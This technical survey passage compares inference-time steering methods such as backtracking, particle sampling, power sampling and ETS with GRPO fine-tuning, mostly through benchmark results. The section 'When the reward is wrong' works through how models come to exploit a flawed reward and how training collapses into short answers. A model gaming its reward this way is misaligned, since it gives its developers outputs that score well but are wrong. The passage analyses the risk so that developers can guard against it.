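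The main practical weakness is that a few particles can end up with almost all the weight. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, then 100 weighted particles are about as effective as two equally weighted ones. Resampling helps, but most of the surviving particles are then copies of the same few ancestors. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *FluxLite* that adding particles achieves little here and that the sampler needs a better proposal.

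Any change to the proposal can be offset by a change in the weights, which keeps the target the same. Ren and colleagues use this freedom to choose, at each step, a proposal that makes the weights vary as little as possible. If the weights did not vary at all, the sampler would not need them. The method works on discrete diffusion models without extra training. On small problems with a known answer, it reduced the final KL divergence from the target by a factor of up to 115 compared with standard Feynman–Kac sampling. On the Ising model, a grid of interacting magnetic spins, it reduced the squared error in the correlations between spins by a factor of 5 to 7 on average.

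### Backtracking on the tree of prefixes

A particle method discards a bad prefix only if it has a better one to copy. VGB, the algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, works on one answer and sometimes deletes its latest token. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the prompt at the root and finished answers at the leaves, and takes a random walk on it. At a prefix s, the walk stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to a neighbour, chosen in proportion to these weights:

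- ĥ(s) for deleting the latest token
- p(a | s) ĥ(sa) for adding the token a.

The possible next tokens have the same relative weights as in simple steering. The chance that a move is a deletion is ĥ(s)/(ĥ(s) + m(s)), which is 1/2 when the estimate is consistent and higher when the prospects after s are worse than estimated at s.

This fixes the earlier failure caused by an estimate that arrives one token late. Like simple steering, the walk adds 0s and 1s equally often at first, but one step later the estimates show which one it added. Away from the ends of the answer, a move deletes the latest token 65% of the time if it is a 0 and only 41% of the time if it is a 1.

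Suppose the walk visits each unfinished prefix s with probability proportional to p(s)(ĥ(s) + m(s)), leaving out ĥ(s) at the root, and each finished answer x with probability proportional to p(x)ĥ(x). The flow from s to sa is then proportional to p(s) p(a | s) ĥ(sa), and the flow back is proportional to p(sa) ĥ(sa). These are equal because p(sa) = p(s) p(a | s). The flows balance on every edge of the tree, so the probabilities do not change over time. Since ĥ(x) = exp(r(x)/β) at the leaves, the walk visits finished answers in exactly the proportions of p⋆. Errors in ĥ at unfinished prefixes change only how much time the walk spends on unfinished prefixes.

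*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves how quickly this happens. Assume that the final reward is exact and that ĥ is within a factor 1 + ε of h at every prefix. After a number of steps on the order of

H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

ignoring further logarithms, the walk is at a finished answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it is, its distribution is within total variation δ of the tilted distribution. If the walk stops at an unfinished prefix, the sampler runs it again, so obtaining an answer takes on the order of H³ steps in all. For 100 tokens, that is 10,000 steps per run and a million altogether, before constants. Making the walk linger at the leaves reduces the total to about H². The value error affects the running time but not the final accuracy, because δ can be as small as desired for any fixed ε.

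A different theorem drops the requirement of accuracy at every prefix and does not assume an exact final reward. It assumes only that, at each length, ĥ/h and h/ĥ both average at most 1 + ε over the target's prefixes. The sampler takes on the order of H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps and returns the walk's position at a random time. The guarantee is one of coverage. Except for a set of answers with total target probability δ, every answer x has a probability of at least

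δ p⋆(x) / ( 48 H (1 + ε)² )

For 100 tokens with ε = δ = 0.1, an answer can therefore be up to 58,000 times rarer under the walk than under the target p⋆. Adding best-of-N to the walk uses this coverage to find high-reward answers, but they are not samples from p⋆.

Particle methods have one clear advantage over the walk. They can advance all particles in parallel and finish in about H rounds, while the walk must take its steps one at a time.

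### What backtracking achieved in experiments

The experiments stopped the walk at the first finished answer, which saves time but can bias the output. On the three-letter task with a trained value network, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than simple steering, and its advantage grew with length. On the parity task, where the value is hard to learn at many positions but easy just after them, VGB needed less running time to find a correct answer, and this advantage also grew with length.

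The bracket task used a small transformer trained on balanced strings of 32 brackets. Square brackets were four times as common as round ones in training, so the model often failed to complete an opening of 16 round brackets. The value network learned from 10,000 completions of one such opening. The comparison methods chose among 2 to 32 candidate blocks of 1 to 16 brackets. None of their settings produced completions that were both more accurate and more varied than VGB's.

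Qwen-2.5-0.5B had to write valid Python tests for a function that appends an item to a list. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid tests each, the error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for simple steering. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used, and 37% of each method's tests were distinct.

Backtracking also helps when the only guide is a yes-or-no constraint. In one task, the model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". Masking forbidden tokens often leaves the model with an opening that has no natural continuation. For backtracking, the value estimate ĥ was zero after any "e" and otherwise grew by a factor of 1/α with each token written, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.9, if the allowed tokens hold only 30% of the next-token probability, the next move is a deletion with probability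 0.75. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences from backtracking more coherent than those from masking.

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to models that reveal hidden positions, where a backward move hides a position again. The sampler scores only a shortlist of possible reveals because there are too many to score them all.

### Adaptive acceptance thresholds

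Madhow and colleagues reduce the computation needed to test one step at a time. If the estimated V/β never exceeds B, a sampler can accept each proposed next state s′ with probability exp(V(s′)/β − B). This is correct for the estimated values, but with B = 5, the sampler needs about 3,000 proposals to take one step from a state whose possible successors all have V/β near −3.

Learnable Chernoff Baselines replaces B with a threshold that depends on the current state. With a threshold of −2.5 in the same situation, the sampler accepts about 61% of proposals. However, a successor above the threshold would need an acceptance probability greater than 1, which is impossible, so the sampler picks it slightly too rarely. The user sets a limit δ on how often this may happen. A Chernoff bound, which uses the average of an exponential to limit the probability of large values, then determines how far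 above the typical value the threshold must be. A smaller δ makes sampling more accurate but requires more proposals. The method trains the thresholds for each step on states that the sampler reaches using the earlier thresholds, which avoids a mismatch between training and use.

One test used a two-dimensional diffusion model with 95% of its probability in one cluster and 5% in another. Only points on the far side of the smaller cluster earned a reward, and the base model produced such points about once in 1,000 samples. The method needed 5.5 times the computation of an unsteered sample, compared with 69 times for rejection sampling with a fixed bound. It also achieved results similar to those of best-of-N with a seventh of the model queries.

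Both kinds of step-by-step rejection failed to match the true target distribution in this test because they sample from the distribution defined by the learned values. Adaptive thresholds let them do this with less computation but do not correct the values. Choosing the output with the highest true reward from every three brought the distribution close to the target.

Madhow and colleagues also steered LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, with a third of a point for each correct letter:

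| Method | Average reward | Model queries, relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best of 2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Fixed bound, β = 0.3 | 0.863 | 1.98 |
| Fixed bound, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Adaptive thresholds, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Adaptive thresholds, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The adaptive thresholds needed 20% to 40% fewer queries than best-of-2 to reach a comparable reward. In a further test, a value network trained on 410 prompts asking for polite but firm replies also worked on 102 new prompts. The steered model again earned more reward than best-of-N for the same number of queries.

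## What each approach guarantees, costs and achieves in tests

Both approaches target the tilted distribution p⋆, but their guarantees and computational requirements differ. In the table, "corrected steering" refers to the rejection, particle and backtracking methods, which use extra samples to correct for errors in the value estimate.

| Approach | Guarantee | Main assumption | Per prompt or on average | Cost to set up | Cost per output | Access needed |
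|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact steering | Outputs follow p⋆ | Exact h at every step; for images, also the right starting noise | Per prompt | Infeasible for large models | One generation, once h is known | Step probabilities or drift |
| Steering with an estimate | Value error limits the distance from p⋆ | Small average error in V/β; bounded r/β | On average, if a network learns the values | A value network, or none if sampling supplies the values | One generation plus value estimates at each step | Step probabilities or drift |
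| Corrected steering | Distance from p⋆ goes to zero as samples increase | Exact final reward; enough coverage | Per prompt | None beyond the value estimate | From a few generations to thousands | As above, plus the reward of each finished output |
| Fine-tuning | KL divergence from p⋆ equals the score shortfall divided by β | KL penalty; exact equality also needs a network that can represent p⋆ | On average | A training run for each reward and β | One generation | Weights, during training |

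A guarantee that holds on average over prompts can be much weaker than one that holds for each prompt. Tan and Hong show that KL-penalised training on rewards that a program can verify amounts to minimising the KL divergence from p⋆, averaged over prompts. An average of 0.02 could mean 0.02 on every prompt, so that no event's probability is off by more than 0.1. It could also mean 2 on one prompt in 100 and zero on the rest, which guarantees nothing about that one prompt. The guarantee also applies to the network as the training program runs it, and Zhang notes that serving software can give different probabilities even with identical weights, for example because of quantisation.

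Corrected steering works on the prompt at hand, but it needs good candidates and a reward accurate enough to pick them out. Suppose the base model gives a good answer with probability at least γ on every prompt. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, note that (1/γ) log(1/ε) candidates include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, this is 461 candidates at γ = 1% and about 460,000 at one in 100,000. Most theory takes the reward's accuracy as given, but Hanneke and colleagues study when a selector can learn a right-or-wrong reward from labelled answers. They prove that it can do so exactly when there is a limit to how many pairs of answers the candidate reward functions can rank in every possible combination.

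### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

A frozen model can also supply its own reward. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(x)^α. This is the tilted distribution for the reward log p(x) with β = 1/(α − 1), so its α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. The h-function is the average of p(x)^(α−1) over the base model's continuations.

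Low-temperature sampling is a related method that takes less compute. It raises each next-token probability to the power α and ignores the continuations. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two-token answers. The first token is A with probability 0.6. After A, the next token is A with probability 0.9, while after B both tokens are equally likely. At α = 2, answers start with B 21% of the time under the power distribution and 31% under low-temperature sampling. The power distribution gives B less weight because no single answer that begins with B is very likely.

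Karan and Du's sampler writes blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it tries ten times to revise the text so far. Each time, it picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new text by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares the two texts' probabilities. With enough attempts, the samples would follow the power distribution. The comparison models were trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests.

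| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

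GRPO scored about four points higher than power sampling on mathematics with the Qwen models, and power sampling scored higher on code. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature alone added 19.4 points, compared with 25.2 for power sampling. The Phi results are weak evidence about well-run training, because GRPO barely improved the model on the subject it was trained on.

Power sampling also kept more diversity than GRPO. On MATH500, Karan and Du measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k answers solves. Power sampling beat GRPO for every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. It generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, for answers averaging 679 tokens. This multiplier grows in proportion to answer length, so a 6,000-token answer would need about 78 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

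Later samplers are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses particles. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler and matches or exceeds its scores in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting around uncertain tokens, which makes sampling up to 12.6 times faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the look-ahead from sampled continuations and raised Qwen2.5-7B to 75.6% on HumanEval.

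### A harder test

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using newer models, their own GRPO training and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. They added problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
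| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the GRPO gain on MATH500 and gave no consistent gain on the AIME. Its one clear AIME improvement, for Qwen3-4B on the 2025 exam, only matched the result of always choosing the most likely token. In Karan and Du's earlier tests, power sampling recovered about 87% of the GRPO gain for the Qwen models.

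Part of the discrepancy arises because Zhang and colleagues use ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 as their baseline, which already captures some of the sharpening. Karan and Du's recovery also falls, to 61% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 70% for Qwen2.5-7B, when measured from their own low-temperature baseline. Longer answers probably explain some of the rest, since the sampler has more text to revise with the same number of attempts. On the AIME, power sampling raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%.

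### Similar scores and equal distributions

None of these tests could show that steering equals fine-tuning, because the sampler and the trained model had different rewards. Power sampling favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, whereas GRPO favours correct answers.

Even with a shared reward, equal accuracy would not show that two models are equally close to p⋆. Suppose the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. A model that solves the problem 90% of the time, and keeps the base model's relative probabilities among right answers and among wrong answers, has a KL divergence of 0.54 from p⋆. A model that always writes the same correct answer is 100% accurate, but its divergence is 6.9 if p⋆ gives that answer a probability of 0.1%.

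Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, come closest to a matched test of the two approaches. They try to sample from the power distribution with a frozen model, and also fine-tune a model towards it using the reward log p(x) and a KL penalty. They found that the samplers did not accurately sample the power distribution. With 64 particles, the effective number of particles fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final answers had only six distinct openings among them. Changing the exponent α had little effect on how likely the sampled answers were.

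A simple search that repeatedly copies the most likely partial answers achieved most of the particle method's gain. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for the particle method. Both therefore seem to succeed by finding likely answers, without reproducing the power distribution.

The fine-tuned models came closer to the target, but their test scores were mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning gave 78.4% on MATH500 and the particle method 76.9%. For Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuning gave 43.6% and the particle method 46.6%. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short answers, which the samplers avoided only because they did not reach the target. The reward favors short answers because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If an answer has 100 extra tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the tilt at α = 4 reduces its weight by a further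 factor of about 50 trillion.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained a model on the weighted outputs of a particle sampler. On 250 MATH500 problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one answer per problem, the 16-candidate sampler scored 79.2%, and the trained model scored 78.4% with one answer per problem. Training thus kept 94% of the sampler's gain, but it reduced the estimated divergence from the target power distribution by only 22%. The trained model also sampled at low temperature, which would have sharpened its distribution a second time if training had reached the target.

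### Energy-guided test-time scaling

Li and colleagues steer towards p⋆ more directly with the sampler described earlier, energy-guided test-time scaling (ETS), which estimates h by completing each candidate a few times. Since the true answer is unavailable during generation, the reward is 1 if a completion matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives average accuracy over HumanEval, GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and two mathematics tests. Times are relative to ordinary generation.

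| Model | Unsteered | Best-of-N | ETS | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.0% | 51.7% (3.5×) | 54.8% (7.2×) | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6% | 66.3% (5.2×) | 69.3% (7.4×) | 66.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 46.7% | 48.9% (17.4×) | 51.0% (30.6×) | 46.4% |

ETS had the highest average for all three models. If the sampler and the trained model had both reached the optimum for the same reward and β, they would have tied. The lead therefore reflects different targets, imperfect training or both. Each trained model also wrote only one answer, while ETS compared many. Best-of-N already beat the trained models on average, so part of the advantage comes simply from comparing answers. A fairer test would also sample several answers from the trained model and vote over them.

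### Can training reach answers that the base model cannot?

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. Zhang and colleagues' results on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B support this. The table gives pass@k, including for a hybrid that samples from the base model but takes the GRPO model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differ.

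| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| GRPO | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

If we could always pick out a right answer when one appeared, four attempts by the base model would match one by the GRPO model. When both models get 256 attempts, the GRPO model no longer has an advantage. These results therefore don't show that training enabled the model to solve problems the base model couldn't, although pass@256 can't capture everything a model might eventually produce.

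The hybrid changes about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average answer. None of these tokens is the base model's first choice, so the base model gives each a probability of at most 1/2 and would choose all 250 on its own less than once in 10^75 answers. It still solves about as many problems as the hybrid in 256 attempts, because it reaches the answers in other ways. The hybrid's lead over the GRPO model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. The hybrid also has to run both models at every token.

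Forcing the base model to begin with the single token "Alright", as the GRPO model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, to imitate how the GRPO model checks its work, more than halved the base model's accuracy. The benefit depends on which token is chosen and where, and a good value estimate would identify both.

### When training pays for itself

Let T be the one-off cost of training, with one ordinary generation by the base model as the unit. If steering costs c_s per output and the tuned model costs c_t, training becomes cheaper after

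N = T / (c_s − c_t)

outputs. If steering needs its own value network, subtract the cost of training that network from T.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues generated 9,600 answers during training. As a rough estimate, generating an answer takes one unit of arithmetic, scoring it with a second model takes another, and updating the weights takes three, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass. That is five units per answer, so T = 48,000. The larger run in the table is hypothetical. For ETS, measured time is a proxy for arithmetic.

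| Steering method | Cost per output | Break-even, 9,600 training answers | Break-even, 1 million training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle sampler, 16 candidates | 16 | 3,200 outputs | 330,000 outputs |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 8.84 | 6,100 outputs | 640,000 outputs |
| ETS on Qwen3-8B | 7.35 | 7,600 outputs | 790,000 outputs |

Tuned models can also take more compute to run. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the GRPO model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model. If c_t is 2 instead of 1, the break-even point for ETS and the small run rises to about 9,000 outputs.

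A popular service passes these thresholds quickly, so training saves it computation. Steering takes less computation when each reward is used for few requests. If a user's personal reward is used for 50 requests, the 16-candidate sampler needs 750 extra units, compared with 48,000 for a training run. The calculation leaves out failed training runs, which would strengthen the case for steering, and the longer wait for each steered answer, which would strengthen the case for training.

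### When the reward is wrong

If the learned reward equals the true reward plus an error e(x), the tilted distribution multiplies each answer's probability by an extra exp(e(x)/β) before normalising. At β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 1 multiplies its odds against a correctly rated answer by about 22,000. Exact steering and ideal fine-tuning have the same output distribution at the same β, so the error affects both equally, and keeping the weights frozen doesn't protect against it.

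Take the earlier problem that the base model solves 20% of the time. Correct answers score 1 and ordinary wrong answers 0, but one answer in 10,000 is wrong and scores 2. For both approaches, the ideal output is:

| β | Correct | Exploits the flaw | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.06% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.2% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 91% | 7% | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 92% | 1.92 |

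The learned reward keeps rising down the table, while accuracy rises and then falls sharply, so a developer who chose a setting by learned reward alone would pick the worst one.

Approximate methods can differ in how much they exploit the flaw. Best-of-10, for example, keeps the flawed answers below 0.1% at any β. This protection weakens as N grows, a danger that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) also stresses. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, the methods they compared with ETS similarly got markedly worse with more samples, which they attribute to noise in the scores used to choose between answers.

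Exploitation can start late in training. If one in 10,000 of the initial model's answers exploits a flaw, a run that samples 9,600 answers from that model has a 38% chance of including no such answer. But once an update makes these answers more likely, later batches contain more of them, and the model can shift toward them quickly. A short run that looks safe is therefore weak evidence that a longer one will be safe.

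Chang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is vulnerable to over-optimisation and can make a model forget what it knew, whereas steering preserves the pretrained model. In their grid test, fine-tuning ended further from p⋆ than steering with a learned h. But steering preserves only the model's weights, so a flawed reward would still distort its outputs.

In Talwar and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned model followed the flawed reward and collapsed into short answers, but the weaker samplers did not, which shows how approximations can differ in practice. The majority-vote reward in ETS has a different flaw, because it favours the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If the base model gives one wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one 20%, exact steering towards the majority at β = 0.1 cuts the chance of the right answer to 0.003%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026)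 warns that sharpened samples can also form a stable but incorrect consensus, which a vote would not reveal.

### Control over the correction

Steering makes it easier to change the objective. Since ETS computes its values during generation, an operator can give each request its own reward or β. With a tuned model, a new reward requires a new training run, and rescaling the correction changes β only approximately.

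An operator, or anyone else who has the weights, can remove steering by running the base model alone. Steering therefore cannot enforce a safety limit on a model whose weights are public. Fine-tuning puts the correction in the weights. The developer can still undo it by returning to a saved base model or detaching LoRA weights, but a user who has only the merged weights cannot. Keeping the base model also helps with oversight, because comparing its probabilities with the fine-tuned model's shows where training changed the choices. Zhang and colleagues found their 4% of tokens this way.

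A value network or a set of tuned weights may do worse on new kinds of prompts. Corrected steering with an exact reward is less affected, because inaccurate values only make it slower. Tuned weights often transfer well. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained four models only on mathematics questions, and their scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval rose by 3.5 to 5.3 points. GRPO, starting from one of the same models and generating the same number of answers, gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

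Training can also damage other abilities. Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score fell from 21.3% to 13.4% after GRPO training on mathematics. In Li and colleagues' tests, GRPO lowered Qwen3-1.7B's GPQA score from 29.8% to 25.3%. The KL penalty limits changes only on the training prompts, so it may not prevent such damage elsewhere. An operator can apply steering only to the requests it is meant for, which leaves the base model's behaviour on all others unchanged. On the requests it covers, exact steering would have the same side effects as ideal fine-tuning.
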